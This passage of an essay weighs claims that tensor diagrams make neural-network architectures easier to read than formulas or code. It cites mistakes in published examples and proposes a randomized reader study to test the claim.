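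Barbiero opens with a formula that sums over i,

$$\sum_i \sigma(x_k\, w_{kri})\, t_{krij},$$

and argues that it hides a simple fact, which is that each feature k is processed separately. To see this, a reader has to find k in all three tensors and check that the sum doesn't run over it. In a diagram, k is one wire that passes through every shape. He says that working through the formula takes time and leads to errors, but he reports no study of readers. Taylor's statement that diagrams are easier to parse at a glance is likewise a judgement. Chiang, Rush and Barak, who proposed named axes, judged the other way.

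Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon pointed out in 1987 that a diagram and a text can contain the same information but require different amounts of searching to use. By that argument, a tensor diagram should help most where the reader of a formula has to match letters, as in the ten-tensor ladder. It should not help with questions about training, since the drawing doesn't contain the answers.

The mistakes in the published examples are weak evidence about whether diagrams help readers, but they suggest errors that a test could check for. Taylor's induction-head code had a reversed matrix, and Barbiero's code looks up positions by word. Both authors are fluent in the notation, and the drawings didn't prevent either error. These two cases don't show how often people make such errors without diagrams.

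Madsen and colleagues did test people, but on the concept labels, and in blind comparisons the raters endorsed the labels the pipeline produced. A similarly direct study of diagrams could randomly assign readers to see the same architecture as a formula, code or a diagram, and measure how quickly and accurately they answer questions such as which indices are summed or whether one token can affect another. Some versions would contain a planted error, such as a transposed attention pattern. Readers would need to practice the notation first, because most programmers already read code, and without practice the test would mainly measure their familiarity with each format.
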